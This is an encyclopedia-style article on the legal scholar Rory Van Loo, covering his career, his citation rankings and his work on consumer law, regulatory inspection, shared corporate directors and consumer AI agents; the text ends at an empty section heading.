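# Rory Van Loo: career and scholarship in consumer law, regulation and technology

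## Who is Rory Van Loo, and what posts has he held?

Rory Van Loo is an American legal scholar who studies how governments should regulate businesses that sell to the public, including banks, retailers and digital platforms such as Amazon. He is a tenured associate professor of legal studies and business ethics at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Before that he spent about nine years on the faculty of Boston University School of Law. According to his Wharton faculty profile, *Rory Van Loo*, he studies how changes in technology, markets and society "invite a rethinking of the regulatory framework for consumer-facing businesses". In much of his writing, he asks whether government should routinely inspect large companies, as it already inspects banks. His recent research concerns AI agents that shop for people. In 2025 he testified before a US Senate subcommittee on antitrust.

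Before he became a professor, Rory Van Loo helped set up bank examinations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), one of two federal agencies that do much of the enforcement of consumer law in the United States. Consumer law governs how businesses may treat people who buy or use their products, and covers matters such as false advertising, hidden fees and loan terms. The other agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), dates from 1914 and covers most of the economy. It can prohibit unfair and deceptive practices, usually by investigating a particular company and bringing a case against it. Congress created the CFPB in 2010, after the financial crisis, to protect people who use mortgages, credit cards, bank accounts and other financial products. The CFPB can sue too, but it can also send examiners into large banks to check their records and practices, whether or not anyone suspects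 wrongdoing.

### Training and early career

He came to law from computing. At Pomona College, a liberal arts college in California, he majored in science, technology and society with a focus on computer science, and graduated as valedictorian. A Thomas J. Watson Fellowship followed, a grant that sends new graduates abroad for a year to pursue a project of their own. His project was the social impact of the internet, and it took him to Argentina, Costa Rica, Côte d'Ivoire, India, Mali, Peru, Senegal and Vietnam. (A conference biography from 2017, Stanford Law School's *Rory Van Loo*, has the internet's economic impact as the subject instead.)

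At Harvard Law School, Van Loo was a senior editor of the *Harvard Law Review* and finished in the top tenth of his class. His first specialty seems to have been bankruptcy. In his January 2026 CV, he lists a Harvard prize in bankruptcy law, and his first full article, *A Tale of Two Debtors* (2009), was about racial disparities in bankruptcy. He was also a teaching assistant for Harvard's Negotiation Workshop, which is relevant to the courses he taught later.

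By the time that article came out, he was a management consultant. He joined McKinsey & Company in Minneapolis as an associate in 2007 and became an engagement manager, who runs client projects day to day, in 2009. He conducted empirical studies for multinational companies on mergers and acquisitions, finance, marketing and organizational design. According to Stanford Law School's biography, the clients were consumer companies and some of the studies concerned sales. Van Loo therefore spent four years working for companies that sell to consumers, which is an uncommon background for a consumer protection scholar.

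In 2011 he moved to Washington and joined the team that built the CFPB. His formal title, according to a 2024 CV, was policy analyst, and he served as a senior advisor on the supervision of big banks. Stanford Law School describes the task as laying the foundation for that supervision. The job was short, as his CVs list it only for 2011, and he started teaching at Harvard the same year. The experience still influenced his scholarship. *Helping Buyers Beware: The Need for Supervision of Big Retail*, a 2015 article, extends the idea of bank-style oversight to large stores.

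From 2011 to 2013 he was a lecturer at Harvard Law School, where he taught advanced multi-party negotiation and dispute systems design, the study of how organizations set up procedures for handling complaints and conflicts.

He then prepared for an academic career by taking a PhD in law at Yale, a research doctorate for people who already have a law degree and want to become law professors. He earned it with distinction. His dissertation was titled *The Law of Consumer Markets*, and his 2025 CV lists Daniel Markovits as chair of the committee, with Ian Ayres and Anne Alstott as members. All three are Yale law professors. In 2022, Van Loo and Markovits wrote with Barak Richman on consumer law and economic inequality. While at Yale, Van Loo also taught a reading group on consumer law with William Eskridge, another professor there.

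### Academic posts and affiliations

Van Loo was a resident fellow from 2014 to 2016 at Yale Law School's Information Society Project, a center for research on law and new information technology. A resident fellowship is a temporary research post that often leads to a permanent job. He has been an affiliate fellow since 2016, a much lighter commitment that he has kept while working full time for other universities.

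Boston University School of Law hired Van Loo as an associate professor in 2016 (BU Law, 2016), and he became a full professor in 2021. He also held an internal research title there, Michaels Faculty Research Scholar. Most of the articles discussed in later sections date from his Boston years.

In the fall of 2024 he returned to Harvard Law School as a visiting professor for a semester, while keeping his job in Boston. That year he also became associate faculty at the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's research center on the internet and society, and he kept that affiliation after the visit ended. The center describes him as a Wharton professor who is now researching agentic commerce, meaning purchases that AI agents make or help to make.

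Van Loo went to Wharton in 2025, at first as a visitor, but public sources differ on his position since then. The top of his January 2026 CV lists him as an associate professor at Wharton. Further down the same page, he is listed as a visiting professor there, "2025 – present", and as a professor at Boston University, "currently on leave". The 2025 version of the CV gave 2025 as the end date for the Boston post but still included the note about leave. BU Law's directory still listed him as a professor of law in May 2026.

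According to the minutes of the University of Pennsylvania's *Winter Stated Meeting* (2026), the trustees approved his appointment as a tenured associate professor in the standing faculty on March 6, 2026, effective January 1, 2026. "Standing faculty" is Penn's term for its permanent professors, and the minutes list visiting and adjunct teachers separately. So he was a visitor in 2025, on leave from Boston, and has been a permanent member of the Wharton faculty since the start of 2026. The trustees voted some weeks after he released the January CV, which may be why he had changed its heading but not the entries below it. Wharton and the Berkman Klein Center both now describe his Boston job as a past position, and the directory entry is most likely out of date.

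Van Loo was a full professor in Boston and is now an associate professor at Wharton, which is nominally a rank lower, though the post is tenured and therefore permanent. The minutes don't include a reason for the change in rank. It may simply be that law schools tend to promote people to full professor sooner than business schools do.

His teaching has followed his research fairly closely. In Boston he taught contracts, business organization, financial regulation and The Law of Consumer Markets, a course with the same title as his dissertation. During the 2024 visit to Harvard he taught contracts again, along with Consumer Laws, Markets, and Technologies. An older profile, BU Law's *Rory Van Loo*, lists contracts and consumer technology among the subjects he taught at Harvard before he came to Boston. His own CV lists only the negotiation and dispute courses for that period, so the profile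 probably combines his two periods at Harvard.

The evidence of his teaching at Wharton is weaker. Wharton lists two subjects under "Past Courses" on his page, each with two course numbers. Accountable AI is about how AI systems fail and who answers for the harm, and Other People's Money surveys financial institutions from central banks to payday lenders. The heading implies that he has taught both, but the entries give only general course descriptions, without semesters or an instructor's name, and he mentions neither course in his CVs. It is reasonable to think that he has taught Accountable AI, but this evidence does not confirm it.

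### Honors and the citation ranking

Van Loo received his earliest academic honor in 2017, when Boston University named him a Peter Paul Career Development Professor, one of three across the university that year. According to BU Law's *Rory Van Loo Named a Peter Paul Career Development Professor*, the award goes to faculty who have been at the university for two years or less and have never held a named professorship. It pays a non-renewable three-year stipend and part of the holder's salary. Van Loo said at the time that law professors "rarely get research support this generous".

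The Harvard/Stanford/Yale Junior Faculty Forum, which selected his work in 2017 and 2018, is a better test of the writing itself. The three law schools invite early-career professors to submit papers, and reviewers choose among the papers without knowing who wrote them. This matters more in law than in other fields because students edit most American law reviews and can often see the author's name and school when they decide what to print. Publication in a famous law journal is therefore weaker evidence of expert opinion than publication in a famous economics or medical journal.

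He also received some smaller distinctions in the same years. The *Journal of Things We Like (Lots)*, an online journal in which law professors recommend recent work they admire, featured him in 2017, 2018 and 2020. In 2020 he also received an honorable mention from the Environmental Law and Policy Annual Review, which Wharton's page lists as an "award". In 2024 Boston University's law school, where he is a professor, gave him its Dean's Scholarship Award, an in-house prize that involves no comparison with scholars elsewhere.

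The first honor listed in Van Loo's biographies is his place in a citation ranking by Rob Willey, Melanie Knapp and Ashley Matthews of George Mason University. They ranked him the 14th most-cited legal scholar of 2024, and 8th after adjusting for co-authorship. Their abstract, reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *The Top 100 Legal Scholars Of 2024* (2025), contrasts their method with rankings that add up citations over a whole career. According to Brooklyn Law School's *Brooklyn Law Shines in Top 100 Legal Scholars Ranking* (2025), they aimed to identify the people whose current work has the most influence, without giving an advantage to those with long careers.

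The compilers count citations to the law review articles that each scholar published in a three-year window, then rank scholars by the total. For the 2024 edition, the window ran from 2018 through 2020. WashU Law's *Three Faculty Members Named Top 100 Legal Scholars* gives the source as the HeinOnline Law Journal Library, a large database of legal periodicals. The window lies a few years back because, as the compilers explain in ABA Journal's *Women top list of most-cited law faculty, new study finds*, articles need "sufficient time to demonstrate their citation potential". NYU Law (2025) describes a second list that gives a sole author more credit for each citation than a co-author, with the credit shrinking as the number of co-authors grows.

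Much of Van Loo's result comes from how much he published. He wrote eight full-length articles from 2018 to 2020, all as sole author, which is a third of the 24 listed in his January 2026 CV. Because the ranking adds up citations across articles, a scholar with eight papers in the window has an advantage over one with two, even if those two are better known. Van Loo also had no credit to share, so the adjustment for co-authorship could only help him relative to scholars who write in teams, which is consistent with his move from 14th to 8th. The result is evidence that he was very productive in those three years and that other law professors used his work, but it does not identify any one article as a landmark.

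A scholar's exact rank deserves little weight. The next edition, *The Top 100 Legal Scholars of 2025* (Willey and Knapp, 2026), covers articles from 2019 to 2021. NYU Law's figures for its own professors show that 206 citations were enough for 49th place and 205 for 51st. The gaps are probably wider near the top, where the leading scholar had 670 citations, but a difference of a few places still may not mean much. Wharton's page still cites only the 2024 edition.

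Van Loo stands out less in a different count. Gregory Sisk of the University of St. Thomas and his colleagues collect law journal citations to tenured law professors, and Brian Leiter of the University of Chicago ranks the results, using citations from the latest five years to work of any age. BU Law (2025) reported that Van Loo was among the ten most-cited professors at his own school, which ranked 27th in the country. Five of his colleagues also appeared in Leiter's lists for particular fields, as leaders or runners-up, but he did not. The two counts are compatible, because one that includes old articles favors people who have been publishing for decades, and Van Loo's first article as a full-time academic came out in 2016.

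Both counts share some limitations. *Limits of Leiter's New Citation Study*, a 2007 post on the Legal History Blog about an earlier Leiter ranking, objected that a count confined to a legal database misses influence in books and in other disciplines' journals, and that even a broader count favors people in large fields, where more authors can cite them. A citation also doesn't show whether the citing author agreed. These totals measure attention from other legal academics, so they can't show whether a regulator adopted an idea or whether the idea would work. The 2024 ranking also stops at 2020 and includes no citations to *Consumer Agents*, Van Loo's more recent article on AI agents.

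## How does he think companies should be supervised?

Van Loo wants government to inspect large companies routinely, without waiting for signs of wrongdoing, and he wants some of those companies to police the businesses they deal with. His argument begins with prices. A few dollars matter little to one shopper, but consumer spending makes up about two-thirds of the US economy, so unfair fees could add up to enough to affect inequality. Lawyers tend to treat an unfair fee as a small injustice to one customer, and economists tend to study such fees one market at a time. In *The Public Stakes of Consumer Law* (2022), he calls both approaches valuable but too limited.

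### Overcharge and inequality

In *Broadening Consumer Law* (2019), Van Loo tried to estimate that total. He calls the loss overcharge, the difference between what people pay and what they would pay without some deceptive or anticompetitive practice. Outright lies cause only part of it, since a phone company can publish every term of its plans and still make them so complicated that customers choose badly.

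Economists had measured overcharges in a few markets. People on Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, paid about 30% more for prescriptions because they did not pick the best drug plan. Customers of one mobile carrier paid 8% more for a similar reason. Online sellers of computer accessories earned an extra 6% to 9%, partly through confusing shipping fees. Credit card companies charged interest rates 37% above the competitive level, according to an estimate based on data from 1983 to 1988. Van Loo applied percentages like these to whole sectors of the economy.

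| Type of spending | Annual spending | Assumed overcharge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | $2 trillion | 20–35% | $400–700 billion |
| Retail goods | $2.86 trillion | 6–10% | $172–286 billion |
| Gasoline and other energy | $308 billion | 5% | $15 billion |
| Communications | $236 billion | 5–10% | $12–24 billion |
| Everything else | about $9 trillion | 5–10% | $443–887 billion |

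The total is between $1 trillion and almost $2 trillion a year, at a time when consumers spent about $14 trillion. More than 40% of it comes from the last row, for which he had no usable estimates. Van Loo admits that this part is speculative but thinks it would be less realistic to assume no overcharge there, because airlines, hotels and cable companies use the same pricing methods. That is a good reason to expect some overcharge, but not to assume 5% rather than 1%. The Medicare researchers also compared patients' real choices with a perfect choice by every patient, a standard he concedes is unrealistic.

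Overcharging affects inequality because rich households own most businesses. In *Consumer Agents* (2026), Van Loo notes that the top 1% of households own more than half of all business equity, while the bottom 80% of families do most of the spending. Suppose a store with typical ownership uses a misleading discount to sell a $100 item for $110. If the extra $10 all goes to the owners, the top 1% get more than $5 of it. Middle-income families get a little back through their retirement accounts, but usually less than they were overcharged.

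He then compares overcharge with the rise in inequality. The top 1% earned about 10% of US income in 1980 and close to 20% in 2010, an increase worth about $1 trillion a year. Consumers spent roughly $10 trillion in 2010, so a 10% overcharge on all of that spending would also have come to about $1 trillion. Van Loo considers it "at least plausible" that manipulative pricing was a significant factor in the rise.

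The two sums match because he worked out what rate of overcharge would produce a trillion dollars, so the match is not evidence that consumers overpaid by 10%. Overcharge must also have risen to explain a rise in inequality. If people already overpaid by 10% in 1980, that can't explain why the top 1% pulled ahead afterwards, and his highest estimate, for credit cards, comes from the 1980s. His evidence for an increase is indirect. The leading study of markups, the gap between what products cost to make and what companies charge, estimated that they rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. But markups can rise for reasons unrelated to manipulation, and Van Loo himself cites other economists whose results are consistent with no trend.

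The top 1% wouldn't receive the whole trillion, either. A simple simulation in the 2019 article assumed that senior managers and owners split the overcharge equally. Removing $1 trillion of it cut the top 1%'s share of income from about 20% to about 15%, roughly halfway back to the 1980 level. When he removed $1.5 trillion and assumed that managers received three-quarters of the overcharge, the share fell to 11%. He acknowledges that these assumptions drive the results, which show that overcharge could greatly affect inequality without establishing that it did.

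Daniel Crane, an antitrust scholar, argued in 2016 that companies share much of their monopoly profit with ordinary employees, in which case higher prices would widen the income gap less than Van Loo assumes. Van Loo answers that Crane relied on studies from decades ago. Unions used to win workers part of those profits, but they now represent only about 6% of private-sector employees. This is a fair reason to doubt the old studies, but he has no newer ones that settle the question.

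In *Unequal Ownership* (2025), Van Loo and Ofer Eldar considered how to spread stock ownership more widely, which would also return more of any overcharge to the people who pay it. In an invited response, Guttentag (2025) was enthusiastic and offered one "friendly amendment", that they show in more detail how stopping companies from extracting money from consumers and workers would also reduce wasteful competition. An example might be rival companies that all spend heavily on confusing the same customers.

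Many legal scholars think inequality should be left to the tax system, because taxes do less economic damage than legal rules that redistribute money. Van Loo replies that rules against overcharging are an exception, since they make markets more competitive. Jeff Sovern posted an early abstract of the article on a consumer law blog, in a post titled *Addressing Income Inequality Through Consumer Law*. A commenter called Ted F objected that most such interventions make poorer consumers worse off, citing among other examples the Durbin Amendment, which limits the fees that banks collect on debit card purchases. Van Loo replied in the comments that there is very little research on who gains and who loses, and that repealing harmful laws would itself help poorer consumers.

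The evidence in the finished article is mixed. Banks made up for the revenue they lost under the Durbin Amendment by raising other fees, such as those on checking accounts. But after Congress restricted credit card fees and interest-rate increases in 2009, card companies lost nearly $12 billion to consumers and did not recover it elsewhere, at least in the first two years. Borrowers with low credit scores saved 5.3% of their borrowing costs, compared with 1.6% for those with higher scores. So the design of a law seems to matter more than whether it counts as consumer protection.

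### The case for government inspection

Much of this uncertainty exists because companies keep the relevant data to themselves. They know their costs, test which pricing methods raise profits, and have records of who got a raise afterwards. Van Loo therefore first wants the FTC and the CFPB to collect data on prices and profits regularly. He argues that this needs less justification than restricting what a company may do. To limit the burden, an agency could sample a few companies in each market and come back every few years. The agency would probably still need more staff. When he wrote in 2019, the FTC had about 1,100 employees for both consumer protection and antitrust, while the Internal Revenue Service had over 75,000.

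He had already argued for supervising retailers in *Helping Buyers Beware* (2015), after his time at the CFPB. *Consumer Law as an Axis of Economic Inequality* (Markovits, Richman and Van Loo, 2022) quotes the earlier paper's account of large retailers that "continually fine-tune their pricing algorithms" using data on how customers behave. Amazon, for example, can order its search results so that an expensive product makes the next one look cheap. Shoppers who overpay for this reason rarely know it, so they rarely complain. An inspector with access to the company's pricing tests might find a problem that an agency waiting for complaints would miss.

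In *Regulatory Monitors* (2019), Van Loo showed how common this kind of inspection already is. Federal inspectors, whom he compares to police officers on patrol, decide day to day when and how to enforce the law. They include engineers at the Environmental Protection Agency, examiners at the CFPB and inspectors at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Legal scholars had mostly studied the lawyers who bring cases and the officials who write rules. In an earlier abstract, in Public Citizen's *Van Loo Article*, he argues that inspectors administer the law at least as much as either group. Since the Civil War, Congress has responded to one crisis after another by letting agencies collect documents and enter business premises without suspicion of wrongdoing.

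Van Loo acknowledges that inspection has a serious drawback. The public sees little of what inspectors do, and courts can review little of it. The Administrative Procedure Act, the main law on how federal agencies must make decisions, explicitly excludes inspections. A president can therefore expand or reduce them without much notice. A reviewer for Jotwell, the *Journal of Things We Like (Lots)*, found it striking that inspectors can in effect make rules, enforce them and judge disputes while largely outside the Act. Van Loo still wants more inspectors, but he treats this problem as a reason to design better oversight of them.

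In *The Missing Regulatory State* (2019), he finds it ironic that large technology platforms have mostly escaped such inspection, since Amazon, Facebook and Google conduct the most extensive surveillance of individuals in history. One reason they have escaped it is public fear of government surveillance. People know that agencies such as the National Security Agency have obtained personal data through technology companies, so they may see an inspector inside Facebook as another government spy. Opponents of regulation have used the same privacy argument to protect other businesses, including banks.

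Van Loo calls the conflict between regulation and privacy "largely illusory", because monitoring a company differs from spying on its customers in its purpose, its legal limits and the information it needs. This is convincing for problems like hidden fees, since an inspector can examine the checkout process without knowing who bought what. It is less convincing for personalized prices, because an inspector would need to see at least some customers' personal data, even with the names removed, to find out whether a store uses it to charge people more. Van Loo also argued that the FTC had unused power over technology companies, and Boston University counts the agency's later study of the platforms among his ideas that regulators put into practice.

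More regulation does not always give consumers more power. Markovits, Van Loo and their co-authors compare health care, probably the most heavily regulated US industry, with the diamond trade, which is almost entirely free of public regulation. They find it "far from clear" that health care is the more egalitarian of the two. In both, professional associations set the terms and sellers know far more than buyers. The discussion began as a conversation and they describe it as speculative, but it gives reason to doubt that inspectors will be enough when an industry has already shaped the rules they enforce.

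### Companies that do public work

Government could never inspect every transaction, and Van Loo has written a good deal about private companies that do part of that work. *The Corporation as Courthouse* (2016) is about businesses that settle disputes. His main example is the chargeback, in which a credit card company reverses a payment. If a customer orders a lamp that arrives broken or never arrives, they can dispute the charge with the company that issued the card. Under the Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974, the card company must investigate, and it can hold back the store's money in the meantime. The customer doesn't need to hire a lawyer or go to court.

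Card companies handled about 109 million chargebacks in North America in 2024, according to *Consumer Agents*. Van Loo writes that this is more than the number of cases in all US federal and state courts combined. The comparison is a little loose, since North America is larger than the United States and many chargebacks require far less work than a lawsuit. The average chargeback is under $100, and few people would sue over that amount, so without chargebacks most of these customers would probably get nothing.

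Customers reportedly win the vast majority of these disputes, perhaps because most complaints are justified, or perhaps because stores find it too expensive to fight over small sums. Van Loo has noted that businesses score their customers and give great weight to estimated wealth. If a company used those scores when settling disputes, richer customers might get better treatment, which a public court could not openly allow.

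*The New Gatekeepers* (2020) is about companies that the government requires to police other businesses. Facebook, for example, must monitor app developers' privacy safeguards, and Citibank must audit call centers for deceptive sales practices. The legal basis for these duties varies. The Food and Drug Administration has formal rules that make drug companies check their outside laboratories, while the CFPB uses guidance and enforcement actions to make banks police their contractors. The FTC relies mostly on settlements with individual companies, including Amazon and Facebook. Van Loo considers this the weakest arrangement because a settlement binds only the company that signs it and Congress never explicitly authorized the FTC to recruit companies in this way.

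In *A Public Calling for Private Employees*, Van Loo writes that agencies often shape and even informally manage the compliance departments of large companies. Partly because of that pressure, US companies now have about as many lawyers, compliance officers and risk managers as there are police officers on patrol.

The obvious objection concerns accountability. Suppose Facebook decides that a small developer has broken its privacy rules and removes the developer's app. A government agency that closed a business would normally have to give reasons and allow an appeal, but Facebook can rely on its contract. Van Loo accepts that using companies in this way extends government power "in subtle and arguably unaccountable ways". Others object that a company working for profit will neglect its policing duties when they cost too much, and that relying on it reduces the pressure on politicians to build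 proper public agencies.

Van Loo replies that he doubts Congress would pay for enough public inspectors, so the likely alternative is that nobody checks these businesses. He also argues that the idea is old, because courts have for centuries held employers responsible for wrongs that their employees commit at work, a doctrine called *respondeat superior*. In the late twentieth century, according to the scholars he cites, companies moved risky work to contractors and subsidiaries and so escaped much of that responsibility. On this view, making Citibank answer for its call centers restores an old duty. If an agency exceeds its legal powers, a company can also challenge it in court.

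This is a better answer to the large company's complaint than to the small developer's, because Citibank can sue the CFPB, while a developer that loses access to Facebook has no agency decision to appeal. Van Loo suggests controlling the companies that do the policing through court-enforced duties, government inspections or both. He recognizes that inspections would put off people who liked the idea because it involved less government. Inspections would also bring back the problem from *Regulatory Monitors* that courts can review very little of what inspectors do. He rightly says that the design needs further study.

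### Breakups, liability and shared directors

Van Loo has also written about remedies that need less day-to-day supervision. The most drastic is a breakup, in which a court splits a company into separate businesses after it has violated antitrust law. *In Defense of Breakups* (2020) argues that judges and regulators, who have long considered breakups extreme and very hard to carry out, exaggerate the difficulty, since companies regularly sell or spin off divisions by choice. But executives who choose to sell a division usually want the sale to go well, while a company under a court order may prefer its new competitor to fail, so a court would have to watch for that.

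A milder option is to hold companies liable for harm that others cause through their services. Courts have found that Uber controls its drivers closely enough to be liable when they assault passengers, although taxi companies historically escaped liability for similar conduct. Van Loo returned to the subject in *Foundations for Platform Liability* (2025), written with Kathryn Spier, an economist at Harvard Law School. Liability gives a platform a reason to check its drivers or sellers without waiting for an inspector, but it can also make the platform so cautious that it turns away honest newcomers. Liability has less scope for social media because Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from most liability for what their users post.

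His most empirical work on corporate structure concerns boards of directors. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust law, prohibits the same person from sitting on the boards of two competing companies, because a shared director could pass on secrets or help the companies avoid competing. Lemley and Van Loo (2025) explain in *Overlapping Directors as a Competition Problem* that the violation is "illegal per se", meaning the companies get no chance to justify it. The government does not have to prove that prices rose.

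Earlier researchers could study only companies listed on a stock exchange. In *Anticompetitive Directors*, Miles, Lemley and Van Loo (2025) also studied private companies, using data from PitchBook, a company that tracks private investment. They found 2,309 instances of a person serving on the boards of direct competitors at the same time, according to Stanford Law School's *Award-Winning Antitrust Study Finds Competitors Share Directors Far More Often Than Previously*. This is the number of shared directorships, not the number of companies involved. Many of the directors were senior people at private equity and venture capital firms that had invested in both competitors.

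The American Antitrust Institute, which favors stronger antitrust enforcement, gave the article its annual writing award in June 2026 and called it the first large-scale analysis to cover both public and private companies. The 2,309 instances are not all proven violations. Section 8 has exemptions, such as when the two companies' competing sales are very small, which could apply to many young private companies. The total also depends on how one decides whether two companies compete.

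Nili (2023), in *The Peculiar Case of Horizontal Directors*, writes that shared directors can bring a company industry expertise and useful connections. He adds that they may benefit shareholders by helping companies charge consumers higher prices, which is what Van Loo objects to. Expertise is a better argument for shared directors, but a company can usually get it from someone who doesn't also sit on a competitor's board.

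The study also supports his broader case for inspection. Section 8 is more than a century old and unusually simple to apply, yet companies seem to break it often. By June 2025, the Justice Department had been pursuing shared directors for several years. *Director Interlocks* (2025), a post on a website for corporate lawyers, put the number of resulting resignations at "a few handfuls". Even if four-fifths of the 2,309 instances were lawful, more than 450 would remain.

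## What does he argue about AI agents that act for consumers?

Inspections, breakups and liability all act on the seller. For about ten years, Van Loo has also asked whether shoppers could have their own helpers, such as a program that compares prices, cancels a subscription or moves savings to a better account. *Consumer Agents* defines a consumer agent as a private third party that works for a consumer in dealings with another business. Examples include a buyer's real estate agent and a browser plug-in that looks for a lower price. Van Loo was doubtful about these helpers at first and has become more hopeful, though he still doesn't expect the market to produce good ones by itself.

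### Online advisers and mortgage brokers

By the mid-2010s, US agencies were writing rules to strengthen travel websites such as Expedia, and the CFPB had its own online mortgage calculator. A borrower could enter a credit score, a loan amount and a zip code and see the interest rates that similar people had obtained. In *Rise of the Digital Regulator* (2017), Van Loo questioned two assumptions behind the enthusiasm for such tools: that they police consumer markets effectively, and that they need very little government involvement.

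He compared commercial advice websites to mortgage brokers before the 2008 financial crisis. Brokers hardly existed in 1980, but by 2000 they had more than 65% of the mortgage market. They made borrowing easier, and many borrowers trusted them, yet brokers often earned more by steering a customer into a loan with a higher interest rate. People expect a car salesman to want a high price, but they are less careful with a broker, who seems to be on their side.

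Travel websites can exploit the same trust by giving prominence to companies that pay them. They also face limited competition because new entrants need a lot of data to produce useful results. Van Loo was not much more confident about public tools, which he thought either performed unpredictably or, like the health insurance exchanges created under the Affordable Care Act, took enormous effort to build. According to Jotwell's reviewer, Tom Lin, he recommended more disclosure by private advisers and better funding and performance measures for public ones. He also wanted a common set of rules modeled on the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted for sales and other business dealings.

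Van Loo earlier called it "fiction" to think that the government could effortlessly create good advisers by making companies publish machine-readable data. His proposal now centers on compulsory data sharing, so he has to explain what else is needed.

### Assistants that switch for people

In *Digital Market Perfection* (2019), he turned to software that acts for consumers as well as advising them. He expected automated assistants from companies such as Google and Apple to buy people's groceries, sign them up for cable and move their bank accounts. The main benefit would be easier switching. Many people stay with an expensive bank because finding a better one and moving the account each take an evening. If an assistant did both, the bank could no longer rely on inertia to keep its customers.

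Van Loo warned that sellers such as Amazon, Comcast and Wells Fargo could obstruct these assistants, for example by withholding data or making contracts hard to leave. He concluded that regulators should prevent such obstruction as well as protect consumers from the assistants themselves.

He also saw a danger, which he called hyperswitching, if the assistants worked too well. Suppose a few assistants manage savings for tens of millions of people, and one bank raises its interest rate slightly. The assistants might move a huge amount of money there within a day. The other banks have put most of those deposits into long-term loans and can't get the money back quickly, so some could fail even if their loans were sound. In other industries, a sudden loss of customers could put many people out of work.

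Stock exchanges can pause trading during a panic, but nobody has a similar power to stop assistants from moving bank accounts or cable subscriptions. The agencies that police assistants look for deception and antitrust violations, while those responsible for economic stability have no authority over them. Even the expectation of hyperswitching could be costly, because managers might hoard cash or form conglomerates so that one division could survive if another lost its customers. Van Loo does not consider any of this inevitable, because it could happen only if assistants were both widely used and free to move people's business, and he argues in *Consumer Agents* that sellers have largely prevented that.

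### What Congress did for investors and workers

Van Loo traces the problem to the 1930s, when Congress passed major laws for investors, workers and consumers. For investors and workers, it strengthened helpers that already existed. Stockbrokers, for example, were already helping investors trade. A group of them in New York had agreed in 1792 to deal only with one another, and brokers later went to court to keep outsiders from trading. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, exchanges had to operate as public institutions rather than private clubs, and brokers could recommend only suitable investments. In 1940 Congress gave investment advisers a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the client's interests first.

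The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gave workers the right to organize and choose a representative, and created an agency to enforce that right. Union membership among private-sector workers rose from about 14% that year to 34% ten years later.

To protect consumers, Congress passed the 1938 law that lets the FTC prohibit unfair and deceptive practices. The law covers what a business does to a buyer and doesn't mention anyone who might help the buyer. Van Loo calls this two-party model dyadic and wants a "polyadic" one that includes third parties. He considers the omission understandable. In the 1930s, real estate agents worked for sellers, *Consumer Reports* had only tens of thousands of subscribers, and consumer cooperatives never exceeded 1.5% of retail sales. Few people would have paid someone to visit six stores to save a few cents.

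This history shows that Congress can support intermediaries, but it is weaker evidence that such support makes them effective. Stockbrokers and unions were well established before the laws passed, and Van Loo acknowledges that the effect of the securities laws is hard to isolate. The labor act, as amended, is still in force, yet unions now represent a much smaller share of private-sector workers than in 1935. Legal duties also haven't made every adviser useful. In a field experiment he cites, investment advisers on the whole failed to steer people away from riskier, higher-fee investments.

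His argument about cost is more convincing. To save someone a few dollars, an AI agent can visit every website, add the baggage or cleaning fees to each price and buy the cheapest option, which no human agent could afford to do.

An agent also doesn't have to identify the trick each seller is using. It took the FTC until 2024 to issue a rule against drip pricing, in which a seller shows a low price and adds fees during checkout, though researchers had had good evidence of the harm for at least fifteen years. On social media, where the First Amendment limits what the government can require, a user could choose an agent that filters out harmful posts.

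### How businesses block agents, and how agents go wrong

Many of these tools have been technically possible for years, but Van Loo argues that incumbents, the established businesses whose data or customers an agent needs to reach, have often stopped them with legal threats. The programmer Louis Barclay built Unfollow Everything, a tool that let Facebook users unfollow everyone with one click while remaining friends with them. Users could then choose whom to follow again, and Facebook's algorithm had less material to keep them scrolling. Facebook sent Barclay a letter alleging that the tool broke trademark law and Facebook's terms of service, and shut down his personal accounts.

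Barclay later advised other developers who received such letters. He concluded that resisting a large technology company means risking your finances and years of your life, so it is "completely irrelevant that you're right and they're wrong". Platforms have also relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which bans unauthorized access to computers and carries criminal penalties. Judges have recently become less willing to accept that argument, but a startup may not survive long enough to benefit.

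Incumbents can also cut off an agent's data. PriceZombie compared prices and told shoppers whether they might save money by waiting. It relied on Amazon's application programming interface (API), which lets other programs draw information directly from Amazon. Amazon withdrew access after realizing that the app showed how prices had changed over time. PriceZombie reportedly lost 90% of its revenue within days and soon closed. This account comes from the startup's own farewell post, so Amazon may have had other reasons. An agent without an API can still use bots to copy information from web pages, but this is slower and more expensive, and a small change to a website can break the bots.

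Other agents need access to a customer's account or booking. AutoSlash tracked the prices of rental cars that travelers had already reserved and automatically rebooked the cars if the price fell. In 2012 several leading rental companies denied it access, and it had to stop offering the service.

Some agents harm consumers without any pressure from an incumbent. Honey, a popular shopping app, promised to search for coupon codes for its users at checkout. According to a lawsuit, it instead applied worse coupons that earned it a kickback. Honey's users wanted to avoid searching for coupons themselves, so they were unlikely to notice if it missed a better one.

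Van Loo links this problem to the barriers to access. If data is expensive to collect, an agent may not earn enough from subscriptions and may turn to commissions from the sellers it is supposed to judge. This is plausible, but cheap data would not remove the incentive to take commissions, since an agent could collect them on top of subscriptions.

These cases show that incumbents can destroy a useful product, but not how often this happens. Van Loo notes that nobody has counted the startups affected. Some tools probably failed because too few people wanted them. The tactics have continued with AI, and Amazon recently blocked shopping tools from OpenAI and Perplexity.

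### Privacy as an excuse

Incumbents usually say they block outside tools to protect privacy or security. In *Privacy Pretexts* (2022), Van Loo argues that companies such as Amazon, Meta and Google often use privacy as an excuse to keep information from competitors. Banks have used the same argument to withhold files from the CFPB. He wants privacy law to accommodate "data allies", meaning the digital helpers, competitors and regulators that need personal data to act in people's interests.

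His best evidence is that incumbents share data with many business partners but block tools that might help customers find a better deal elsewhere. Internal Facebook memos also indicate that the company cited privacy when it was trying to block competitive threats.

Van Loo accepts that the privacy claims have some truth, and Facebook's history supports them. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on millions of Facebook users through a third-party app, and Facebook later paid a $5 billion fine for privacy violations related to the scandal. Facebook therefore has a real reason to be wary of outside apps, but it might also want to block a competitor, and a court would struggle to separate the two motives.

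### Access first, then loyalty

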